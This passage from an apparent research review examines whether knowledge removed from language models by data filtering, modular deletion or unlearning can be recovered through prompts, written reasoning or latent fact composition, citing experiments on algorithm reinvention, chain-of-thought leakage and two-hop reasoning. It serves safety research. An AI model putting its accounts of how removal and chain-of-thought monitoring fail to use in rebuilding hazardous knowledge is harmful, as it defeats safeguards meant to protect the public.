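Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of each layer's parameters for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only those parameters. For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

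They then measured how much further training on biology the model needed to catch up with one that had never lost it. It needed 350 steps, as did a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had lost its biology through unlearning caught up in 50 steps. Deleting the reserved parameters therefore seems to have removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as strict filtering, though the method made training around 5 percent less efficient.

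The method is also less affected by missed documents than filtering, where every missed document trains the main network. In a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those parameters too. However, Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology.

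Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each subject, which a developer can delete or keep for trusted users. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and this held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

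Each model's score is how far through training an ordinary model is when it predicts the same text equally well. When half of the training data had no labels, the GRAM model with a module deleted predicted text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85 percent, so GRAM had removed more knowledge of the subject.

These scores are a poor guide to recomposition, because much of the skill in predicting a text has nothing to do with its subject. In an experiment with children's stories, a small model trained without stories on a given topic predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was about 65 percent of the way through training. It presumably relied on general patterns in how stories go, not on anything it had inferred about the topic. Roland and colleagues speculate that in larger models more of the gain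 comes from specialised learning that a filtered model "cannot acquire from core data alone". That is close to the central claim of this view, but they didn't test it separately.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as early research. The company hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Deleting a module can't stop the rest of the network from inferring what the general text implies.

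A reader of Roland and colleagues' post asked whether the method would remain useful once models could re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, even if a user supplied large amounts of background material, because rebuilding a subject takes more computation than recalling it and the developer of a closed model could monitor for attempts. This defence is reasonable, but more modest than a claim that the knowledge can't come back. Monitoring also doesn't help with open-weight models, for which filtering is most useful.

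## The view that written reasoning matters more than hidden inference

The cases against removal and for filtering leave open how a model would reconstruct missing knowledge. A third view is that it would do so mostly in writing. People rarely limit a deployed model to a single forward pass. They let it reason for pages, give it documents, and often let it run code or search the web. By comparison, combining facts inside the network without writing out the steps looks like the weakest way to recover removed knowledge, and a developer who tests only for that will miss most of the risk.

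A model that can write out its reasoning can try more routes from Camila to Wyatt than one that must make the connection in a single pass. It can list what it knows about Camila, reason from the marriage, and start again if that leads nowhere. It can also make many attempts, and the person asking needs only one to succeed, provided they can recognise it.

On this view, written reasoning and supplied text will usually help a user more than hidden inference, but hidden inference still matters. In Treutlein and colleagues' city experiment, the models seem to have worked out the hidden values during training, before they wrote anything. Anything a model infers that way is available to it later, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

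### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that somebody puts back in the prompt. Their example is a model that has learned six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

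Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, so that the model behaves as if it had never read about one. The six features remain, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then write that some cats are big and striped and give them any name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M′ the unlearned one and x a question about the removed subject, they claim that M′(prompt + x) ≈ M(x) for a suitable prompt. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or concept from its prompt without further training. Their definition covers knowledge the model never learned as well as knowledge it lost, so the argument also applies to data filtering. No removal method can do better than a model that was never trained on the material, and even that model can learn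 from its prompt.

Ununlearning requires someone who already has the knowledge. For example, a person who can define a tiger doesn't need a model to tell them what one is. Developers remove knowledge mainly to keep it from people who lack it, and ununlearning by itself doesn't help those people get it. Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment, and they accept that models can't perfectly solve some tasks from a description alone.

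How much the limit matters depends on how much the user has to supply. The user might paste in a complete manual for the model to explain, or describe a concept in a sentence and leave the model to work out the rest from what it retained. Shumailov and colleagues consider both cases. Besides the tiger, they describe a model that has lost a dangerous term but kept enough chemistry to work from a description of what the term refers to. This is recomposition with a hint, and it is more worrying because a user may know what they want without knowing how to get it. Shumailov and colleagues give no evidence of how often it would work.

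Search tools also weaken the limit. If the knowledge is on a public web page, the user or the model only has to find it, so removal protects only what is hard to find or hard to recognise as relevant.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filtering, which screens a model's inputs and outputs rather than its training data. They expect this to be imperfect too, since the harm in a request often depends on context. They also point out that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which requests are worth pursuing elsewhere. Like other monitoring, content filtering offers little protection once the weights are public.

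### Reinventing twenty algorithms

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025), a computer science paper, proposes the most direct test of whether models can rebuild knowledge in writing. A researcher would delete a scientific result from a model, along with everything that leads directly to it, and then check whether the model could derive the result again. Yang wanted to test whether models can make discoveries, but ran no experiment.

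Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried a version of this with 20 textbook algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They targeted each algorithm and left most of the surrounding computer science alone, which is closer to what a developer would do.

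The researchers used three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma-4-12B write a long chain of thought before answering, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a non-reasoning counterpart of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For each algorithm, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model to unlearn it. They asked the copy questions about the algorithm, and a second model rewarded answers that were readable and did not reveal anything about it. On new test questions, 90 to 96 percent of each model's answers showed no knowledge of the target algorithm, averaged across the algorithms. The models kept their general ability with some losses. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 55.2 to 49.6.

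They then gave each unlearned model a programming problem that called for the missing algorithm. The model could reason in writing, run code and submit solutions over as many as 20 rounds. To pass, a program had to give the right outputs within a time limit designed to rule out slower methods. The researchers also checked accepted programs by hand. After each failed submission, the unlearned model itself acted as a reviewer and explained what had gone wrong.

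Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general idea of the approach, and step-by-step instructions in plain language. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
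| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without hints, no model recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms even once.

The two Qwen models are the same size, so the gap between them, 30.1 percent against 6.6, supports the idea that long reasoning matters. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct was originally much worse at these problems. It kept about 17 percent of its original success rate, while the reasoning model kept about 37 percent, so the advantage on that measure is roughly twofold. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was also free to write out steps. The comparison is therefore between a model trained to reason at length and one that wasn't, and it doesn't measure what either could do without written reasoning.

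Two of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attempts at Dijkstra's algorithm show how written reasoning can succeed or fail. In one, the model first submitted code that treated every road as equally long. It then tried Bellman-Ford, a slower method it still remembered, but the program ran out of time. In the fourth round, it thought of scanning all the unvisited points for the nearest one and continuing from there, which is the core of Dijkstra's algorithm, and the program passed.

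In the other attempt, the model also considered handling points in order of distance, but dismissed the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm", which solves a different problem. It was still submitting Bellman-Ford in the twentieth round, and by then it suspected a mistake in the problem statement.

Without a reviewer, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of attempts, and its answers got shorter over successive rounds. The success rate rose to 30.1 percent when the model reviewed its own failures and to 36.6 percent when a stronger model gave feedback. Better feedback made the model succeed more often, but it recovered the same half of the algorithms in all three cases.

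Zhao and colleagues treat their success rates as an approximate upper bound on reinvention, because the unlearning was incomplete. A model that succeeds may have worked out the algorithm or drawn on a remnant of its old knowledge, and both count as successes. Gemma-4-12B showed clear signs of such remnants. After supposedly forgetting Dijkstra's algorithm, it solved the problem in 88.3 percent of attempts, up from 52.3 percent before unlearning, and about a quarter of its answers to the test questions still revealed the algorithm.

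The bound is only approximate because unlearning may also damage skills the model needs or train it to avoid useful ideas. Zhao and colleagues answer the first concern by noting that the models did much better with step-by-step hints, so they could still write the programs.

The second worry is harder to dismiss because, for Dijkstra's algorithm, the researchers also penalised answers that mentioned some related ideas, such as finding shortest paths with a priority queue, which returns the nearest point first. The model rejected this idea in its failed attempt. A model never trained on text about the algorithm wouldn't have learned to avoid such ideas, and might do better.

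The results also differed sharply by difficulty. Zhao and colleagues took ratings from Luogu, a competitive programming site, for problems based on 18 of the algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms without a hint, but no model recovered any of the 6 harder ones. Trouble writing the code doesn't explain these failures, since Gemma-4-12B had solved those 6 problems between 54 and 95 percent of the time before unlearning.

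The Boyer-Moore majority vote, the one failure among the easier algorithms, suggests a better explanation. It finds the item that fills more than half of a list by tracking one candidate and one counter, and it takes only a few lines of code. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never got it right with a general hint but always did with step-by-step instructions, so it could write the program once it had the trick.

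Small models therefore seem able to infer a little beyond what they know, but they seem to get stuck when the next step needs an unexpected idea. The easier algorithms probably appear more often in training text, so more of them may survive unlearning, which may explain part of the pattern.

A second experiment suggests that writing helps models remember as well as infer. Without changing the weights, Zhao and colleagues blocked tokens that begin the name of the target algorithm or a related one. The average success rate fell by 23.2 percentage points across four reasoning models, including two with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The two smaller models had solved the problem for Pollard's rho, a method of factoring numbers, 75 and 88 percent of the time, but could no longer solve it with the tokens blocked.

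Blocking the tokens also lowered the models' scores on two general tests by 3.7 and 6.0 points, which is too little to account for the whole drop. The algorithms were still in the weights, and the models apparently relied on writing the names to retrieve them. So when a model recovers something after a long chain of thought, the writing may simply have helped it retrieve a stored fact.

### Removed content in the chain of thought

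The same ambiguity affects a finding that at first seems to support this view strongly. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied representation misdirection to two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on WMDP, the set of hazardous-knowledge questions from which *Deep Ignorance* took its biology test. Accuracy fell from 62 and 76 percent to about 31 percent for both models, not far above guessing.

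But their chains of thought often still contained relevant material. Another language model judged this true of 19.7 percent of the smaller model's and 31.2 percent of the larger model's, down from 72.5 and 86.5 percent before unlearning.

The model may be rebuilding in writing what it can no longer answer directly, but suppression explains this at least as well. The researchers had disrupted the model's internal activity on the text they wanted it to forget, but hadn't trained it on its own reasoning about that text. Knowledge that stayed in the weights could still appear in its written reasoning.

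The count is also generous, because it includes chains of thought that only add related facts or correctly rule out a wrong option. A model may need only ordinary biology knowledge to do that, so some of these cases may involve real inference. We can't tell how many, because Wang and colleagues didn't separate removed facts that the model's other knowledge implied from those it didn't.

Suppression is easier to recognise when the deleted facts are about invented people. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) taught an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model about 200 fictional authors and then made it unlearn some of them. The model had little other knowledge from which to infer the details of these writers' lives. One method trained it to answer "I don't know" without changing its reasoning. With 1 percent of the authors removed, this method scored 0.92 out of 1 for forgetting in the final answers,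 but only 0.08 in the chain of thought.

Yoon and colleagues also found that some facts the model seemed to have lost came back when they made it skip its reasoning or shorten it to a phrase. If the model had been inferring those facts step by step, removing the steps should have made it worse at recalling them, so the facts had almost certainly been in the weights all along. Testing only with full written reasoning would have made the unlearning look more successful than it was.

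A chain of thought is also an unreliable guide to what the weights contain. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught a model a distinctive phrase about each of 60 fictional authors, then tried to unlearn the phrases. Given a phrase's opening words, the model still produced the whole phrase in 83 percent of its chains of thought and 60 percent of its answers. One could read that gap as a sign of hidden knowledge that appears only in reasoning.

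They then replaced the chain of thought with a short neutral sentence, leaving the weights unchanged. The rate in the answers fell to 37 percent. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the replacement raised the rate to 100 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that the gap neither proves nor rules out that the weights hold hidden knowledge. Their test was small, and they had trained the model to recite each author's biography as it reasoned, so the model may partly have been repeating a habit.

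Developers can try to unlearn the reasoning as well. Wang and colleagues' method also scrambles internal activity during reasoning about the removed subject, and uses mathematics problems to preserve general reasoning. It cut the share of chains of thought with content relevant to that subject to about 1 percent or less, with little loss on mathematics and science tests.

However, Maccoby and Wang (2026) found in *REDaCT* that when this method was used to remove knowledge of fictional authors, the model's reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100 percent of prompts about those authors. The model typically repeated itself or wrote nonsense and never reached an answer. A model that writes gibberish reveals very little, which could explain the earlier result, though that result came from a different dataset and may have a different cause.

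Maccoby and Wang propose checking the chain of thought sentence by sentence instead. When their detector finds a leak, the software cuts the reasoning off there and steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. In their tests, this avoided the collapse entirely. But the method leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it works only while the developer controls how the model runs.

### What reasoning can reach without experiments

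The models in these unlearning experiments were small, and frontier systems can now do far more by reasoning. In May 2026 an internal general-purpose reasoning model at OpenAI disproved a long-standing conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of better ones, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

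*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, in Scientific American, quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to deserving publication in a top journal. OpenAI published more results in August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

This matters for removal because nobody had written the disproof down, so the model can't have recalled it from a suppressed copy or read it in a document that a filter missed. If a developer removed an ordinary textbook theorem from such a model, rederiving it would usually be much easier than finding the disproof. The model would probably also recover many of the nine algorithms that the small models failed to recover.

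That is still an extrapolation. Zhao and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and we can't tell from a company's announcement of a success how often its model failed. Recovering a whole field would also be harder than recovering one theorem, because the model would first have to reinvent the field's concepts. But where the missing knowledge follows from what remains, removal seems likely to delay its recovery at best.

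Much of the knowledge that worries developers can't be worked out by reasoning alone. The answer to the unit distance problem follows from the definition of distance, so enough thought can in principle find it, and mathematicians can check a proof without an experiment. But several answers to how wet a baker's dough should be are consistent with everything in the books, so even a perfect reasoner would need someone to bake a few loaves to find the right one.

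Checking is also harder. A model's prediction about bread dough can be checked only if someone bakes the loaf and reports the result. Yang therefore recommended starting with mathematics and algorithms, where software can verify the result, and leaving physics, chemistry and biology for later.

The difference is one of degree. A better reasoner can shorten the list of plausible answers, so people need fewer experiments to find the right one. Published measurements on similar materials may sometimes settle the question without new measurements. A person or an automated laboratory can also run the tests and give the model the results. Still, success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about laboratory subjects than about software.

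## Do models combine stored facts without writing out the steps?

All three views depend partly on whether a model can combine two stored facts in a single forward pass. If it can't, it can recompose deleted knowledge only during training or in the text it writes, and a developer can at least read that text.

Researchers have measured this ability since 2022, when Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. They counted how often a model that could answer both single questions got the combined one wrong, and called this rate the compositionality gap. As the GPT-3 models got larger, their recall of single facts improved faster than their ability to combine them, so the gap didn't shrink.

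Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that the gap persists in newer models. They tested the models on 18 tasks, such as getting from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year. Even when a small version of Llama 3 could do each step separately, it failed to combine them in 20 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task.

The successes are harder to interpret than the failures, because a model that answers a two-hop question correctly may have combined two facts, or the answer may have been in its training data.

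### Tracing the two hops inside a network

One way around this is to look for the intermediate step itself. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from the public database Wikidata and tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In one prompt, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is the singer, Stevie Wonder.

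To test the first hop, they took the network's internal state just after the words "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as the final layer normally does. They used the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name to measure how strongly the model recalled him. They then changed the song to "Thriller", which someone else sang. If the model identifies the singer, it should recall Stevie Wonder more strongly with the original prompt than the altered one. At the best layer, this happened 71 percent of the time in the smallest model and 78 percent in the largest, against 50 percent by chance.

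For the second hop, they nudged the internal state in whichever direction most increased the model's recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 61 to 65 percent of cases, and the largest model did no better than the others.

The smallest model passed both tests together on up to 46 percent of prompts, against 25 percent expected by chance. The results varied a lot between types of prompt. Yang and colleagues counted the evidence for a type as strong if a model passed both tests on more than 64 percent of its prompts, the rate expected if it passed each test 80 percent of the time. The largest model met this standard on 12 of the 52 types, and the middle-sized model on only 3. One of the few types on which every model met it asked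 for the national anthem of a country that the prompt described without naming.

These tests can detect an influence too weak to decide the answer. The second counts any improvement in the predictions, however small, and neither checks whether the model names the mother correctly. The tests may also miss some composition, because Yang and colleagues looked for one particular route and examined one layer at a time. The study is good evidence that a hidden path from song to singer to mother exists for some kinds of fact, but it doesn't measure how often a user would get the right answer that way.

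### Right answers without the second hop

Correct answers alone don't show that a model combines stored facts, because it can also reach them through shortcuts. Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model should get from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. But it could answer correctly without using 1984, because many documents mention both Johansson and the United States for reasons unrelated to the Olympics, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country.

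Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, searched a public collection of training text to check how many of Press and colleagues' celebrity questions were open to this problem. The celebrity and the answer appeared in the same document for 85 percent of the questions, and for all of those about the capital of a celebrity's country. GPT-3's right answers are therefore weak evidence that it combined facts, though this doesn't prove that it used the shortcuts.

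Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of something similar inside the small Llama 3 model. When it correctly translated a word's opposite into Spanish, they could see the English opposite in its internal states along the way. But they couldn't find a film's director when the model correctly gave the director's birth year. The model may have gone straight from the film to the year, or it may have represented the director in a form their method couldn't read.

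### A test without shortcuts

The same study by Yang and colleagues introduced a set of questions called SOCRATES, from which they tried to remove every shortcut. They started with about 100,000 questions built from Wikidata and dropped any in which some other obvious fact connected the subject with the answer. This rules out the Johansson example, because she was born in the United States. They also dropped questions in which the subject's name revealed the bridge entity, as the University of Washington's name reveals its country. To find the less obvious cases, they asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone and dropped the question if either guessed correctly.

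Next, the researchers dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers searched six public training collections instead, with about 4.8 billion distinct documents in total. About 32,000 questions remained, which the researchers cut to 7,232 by removing some of the most common kind.

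Some shortcuts depend on the model, so the researchers excluded more cases after each test. They told the models to fill in a blank without explaining, and threw out cases in which a model wrote the bridge entity before the answer or listed several candidates. They also threw out a correct answer if the model could still give it when the question left out the subject and mentioned only, for example, "the year the person was born".

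After these exclusions, they calculated what they call latent composability:

latent composability = two-hop questions answered correctly, with both single facts known ÷ two-hop questions with both single facts known

Not knowing the facts therefore doesn't count against a model. The table gives the percentages for the two best of the 41 models tested.

| Model | Country as bridge | Year as bridge | All questions |
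|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. For one correct answer, a model had to connect the Royal University of Law and Economics to Cambodia, and Cambodia to its anthem, "Nokor Reach". A typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain person was born.

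The low overall scores mostly reflect the choice of questions. About 96 percent of the questions in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge, because the search for shared documents eliminated most of the others. If most of the bridges had been countries, the same models would have scored very well on latent composition. The high country scores are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from at most 166 questions.

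Still, shortcuts do not easily explain the country scores. Yang and colleagues ran the country questions through Google Search and dropped any whose subject and answer appeared together on a page. In the five models with enough questions left to judge, latent composability fell by an average of only 3 percent of its original value. Across all question types together, however, shortcuts had a large effect. Scores were about three times as high on a comparison set with nearly the same mix of questions but no precautions against shortcuts.

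The researchers could completely rule out shared training text for only one model, OLMo 7B, whose developers had published its training sequences in order. They found 110 questions for which OLMo learned both single facts at some point in training, never saw the subject and answer in the same sequence, and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly in at least one of its 557 saved versions. This is a generous way to count, but in 12 of the 13 cases OLMo began to answer correctly only after it had learned both facts, as we would expect if it was combining them. Some latent composition therefore seems to arise from ordinary pretraining, even in a small model.

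### Facts about people who don't exist

Researchers who want full control over what a model has read can invent the facts. For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, the person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The model has to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. No document in the original training data could have linked this Russ to Showing.

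They split the triplets into groups of 450 and 243. For the 450, they fine-tuned models on the single facts and on the two-hop questions, with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine such facts. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the single facts and saved the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased each question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. This gave 68,580 training examples.

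In tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They could often combine the facts when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps their accuracy was no better than chance.

A model can answer wrongly and still give the right answer a fairly high probability, so Balesni and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that the two open-weight models gave to the correct city. These were about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers, so as far as the test could detect, the models had made no progress towards the right answer.

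Two attempts to help Llama 3 8B also failed. In one, the researchers trained the first facts into earlier layers than the second facts, in case the order of storage was the problem. In the other, they trained the model to represent the spouse internally while it processed the question. It learned to do so for the people in its training examples but not for those in the test.

#### Facts in the same document

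Llama 3 8B did much better when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. It could then answer some of the two-hop questions without writing out the steps. Putting a few sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the model still gave the right cities more probability than random ones.

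Balesni and colleagues describe this as combining facts, but their tentative explanation sounds more like a shortcut. When Russ and Showing appear in the same document, the model can learn to associate them directly and may answer without using Hay. The model also got some questions right with no fine-tuning when its prompt included both facts among those for ten other couples, but then it could read the facts instead of recalling them.

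#### One invented fact and one real one

For the last experiment, they invented only the first fact. They wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B had already learned a good deal about Scala, so after fine-tuning it on these facts, they could ask it who created her favourite language or when that language first came out.

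Without written steps, the model answered about 20 percent of these questions correctly on average. It knew only about 65 percent of the real facts, so it correctly answered roughly three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts. Since nobody had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, the model couldn't have read the answers or learned to associate her with them. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that models can combine stored facts without writing out the steps.

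The food questions in Treutlein and colleagues' city experiment also required GPT-3.5 to combine a new fact with ones it already knew. It did fairly well on them, which is consistent with the result for Llama.

### Why the second fact may matter more

Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as it learned one of them in pretraining. But in each of these 17 sets, the fact from pretraining was the second in the chain. They didn't report results for a real first fact and an invented second one. Several experiments on small models suggest that models would do poorly in that case.

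In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer network from scratch on facts about meaningless symbols. The network saw every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop examples. After long training, it could combine two facts it had never seen together, provided that the second fact had been the second hop in another example. The first fact didn't need to have appeared in a two-hop example. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same requirement for second facts.

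Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with ordinary English sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group of these people. In the best version of the experiment, the model correctly answered 76 percent of new two-hop questions about that group. For everyone else, the model answered only 1 or 2 percent correctly in every version, including one in which it recalled 97 percent of their single facts.

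This would explain why Llama failed with Russ and Hay but had some success with Scala. No training example had used the birthplace of Hay, or of anyone else in the test group, as the second step of a question, but people have written many sentences that refer to a programming language indirectly and then say something about it. The same explanation might also account for the high scores for countries, as Yang and colleagues suggest, though they stress that nobody has tested it on real pretraining data.

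However, these networks were tiny. The largest that Karmim and colleagues trained had 774 million parameters, and they note that related facts in long natural documents might provide the practice missing from their synthetic text. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) raise a different concern, that controlled studies train networks to predict only the answer, while real language models learn to predict every token. But when they trained a standard network to predict every token, it still answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop example.

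Fine-tuning may also make facts harder to combine. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without written steps, they combined facts they already held 51 to 54 percent of the time. This fell to about 30 percent after fine-tuning changed the first fact, for instance by giving a person a new nationality. Most of the lost ability came back when Shi replaced the model's internal state at the bridge between the two facts with the model's own representation of the new country. The model could therefore still look up the second fact, but fine-tuning had apparently stored the new first fact in a form that this lookup couldn't use.

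Some of that difference may come from shortcuts, which would help a model with the old facts and mislead it about the changed ones. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the small networks trained from scratch failed similarly. But if Shi is even partly right, tests with fine-tuned facts underestimate models' ability at latent composition.

### Which of these tests resembles deletion

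When a developer removes a fact, the supporting facts that remain mostly come from pretraining, often from thousands of ordinary documents. A model's failure to combine two facts about Russ and Hay therefore doesn't show that a developer can safely leave supporting facts in place. The Scala experiment is somewhat closer to the deletion case, although its first fact was new to the model. SOCRATES is closer still, because the models learned both facts in pretraining and probably never saw the subject and the answer together.

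Filtering produces nearly the same situation, because a filter that removes the documents stating an answer also removes most of the text from which a model could learn a shortcut to it. The scores without shortcuts are therefore the ones that apply to a filtered model, and the much higher scores on ordinary two-hop tests overstate the risk.

The match isn't exact, because filters look for dangerous content, not pairs of names. Suppose a family history mentions Camila's marriage to Xavier in one paragraph and Xavier being Wyatt's father in the next. A filter for statements about Camila's child might keep this document, since it doesn't identify her child. The same-document experiment suggests that a model could still learn to associate Camila with Wyatt. Yang and colleagues would have excluded a question about Camila's child, so a filtered model might do somewhat better than their scores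 suggest.

These scores are a poorer guide to unlearned models, because those models have trained on text that states the answer and may still have a shortcut to it or a suppressed copy of it.

None of these studies tested technical concepts, so it is also unclear whether the bridges in a technical subject are more like countries or like years. This matters because the difference between countries (80 percent) and years (6 percent) is far larger than the difference between the two best models. If the results depend on how much practice a model has had using a concept in the second hop, a basic concept that textbooks constantly connect to other things might behave like a country, and an obscure one like a year. A broad filter might then also help by removing much of the text that would have given a model practice in using the supporting facts. That is a guess, but researchers could test it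 with harmless subjects.

Inferring most technical knowledge would also take more than two hops. Yang and colleagues didn't test longer chains because they thought the scores might fall to zero. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on three-hop questions was only 1 or 2 percent, even when the questions were about people whose facts the training text had combined in pairs.

On SOCRATES, GPT-4o combined 92.8 percent of the facts it knew when it could write out the steps, compared with 7.6 percent when it couldn't. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step without writing anything didn't help. There were almost no questions that a model could answer without written steps but not with them, so for these models the ability to combine facts silently added very little to what a user could already get from a chain of thought. It would matter more to a developer who relies on reading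 the chain of thought to notice when a model is reconstructing removed knowledge.

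## What happens inside the network when two facts are combined

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could usually combine two facts when a country linked them but rarely when a year did, so models can evidently reason latently with some facts and not others. If the network's design causes the failures, stronger models of the same design should share them, but if training causes them, better training might remove them.

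Researchers look for the cause of a model's answer in two ways. They can convert the network's internal states into words, but this gives only correlational evidence, because a state can contain a name that the model never uses. They can also change a state and see whether the answer changes, which gives causal evidence.

### The path from one fact to the next

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual path with the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". In the early layers, the list of numbers for the token "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon, the bridge entity. In the middle layers, this information moves to the last word, "is", through attention, the part of each layer that copies information between tokens. Later layers then retrieve Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono.

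Within one forward pass, information never moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. If the network identifies Lennon at layer 20, only later layers can use that result, so one of them must be able to supply the fact that he married Yoko Ono. An earlier layer may hold that fact and use it to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is", because this prompt names him from the start. But that copy can't help with the two-hop question, because the pass has already gone through that layer by the time the network identifies Lennon.

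Each extra hop also uses some of the remaining layers, which limits how many lookups a model can do in sequence. If the model writes "John Lennon" in its output, it avoids both problems, because the name enters the next pass at the first layer.

Biran and colleagues tested this account on six open-weight models, using 82,020 two-hop prompts built from Wikidata. For each model, they dropped prompts it still answered correctly without the song or the word "performer". They then compared the questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could recall both facts.

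They read the internal states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into an unrelated prompt and lets the model describe what that state represents. For correctly answered questions, the table shows the average layer at which the bridge first became readable at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and the average layer at which the answer first became readable at the last word. The last column comes from a repair experiment on the failures.

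| Model | Layers | Bridge readable | Answer readable | Failures repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58 |
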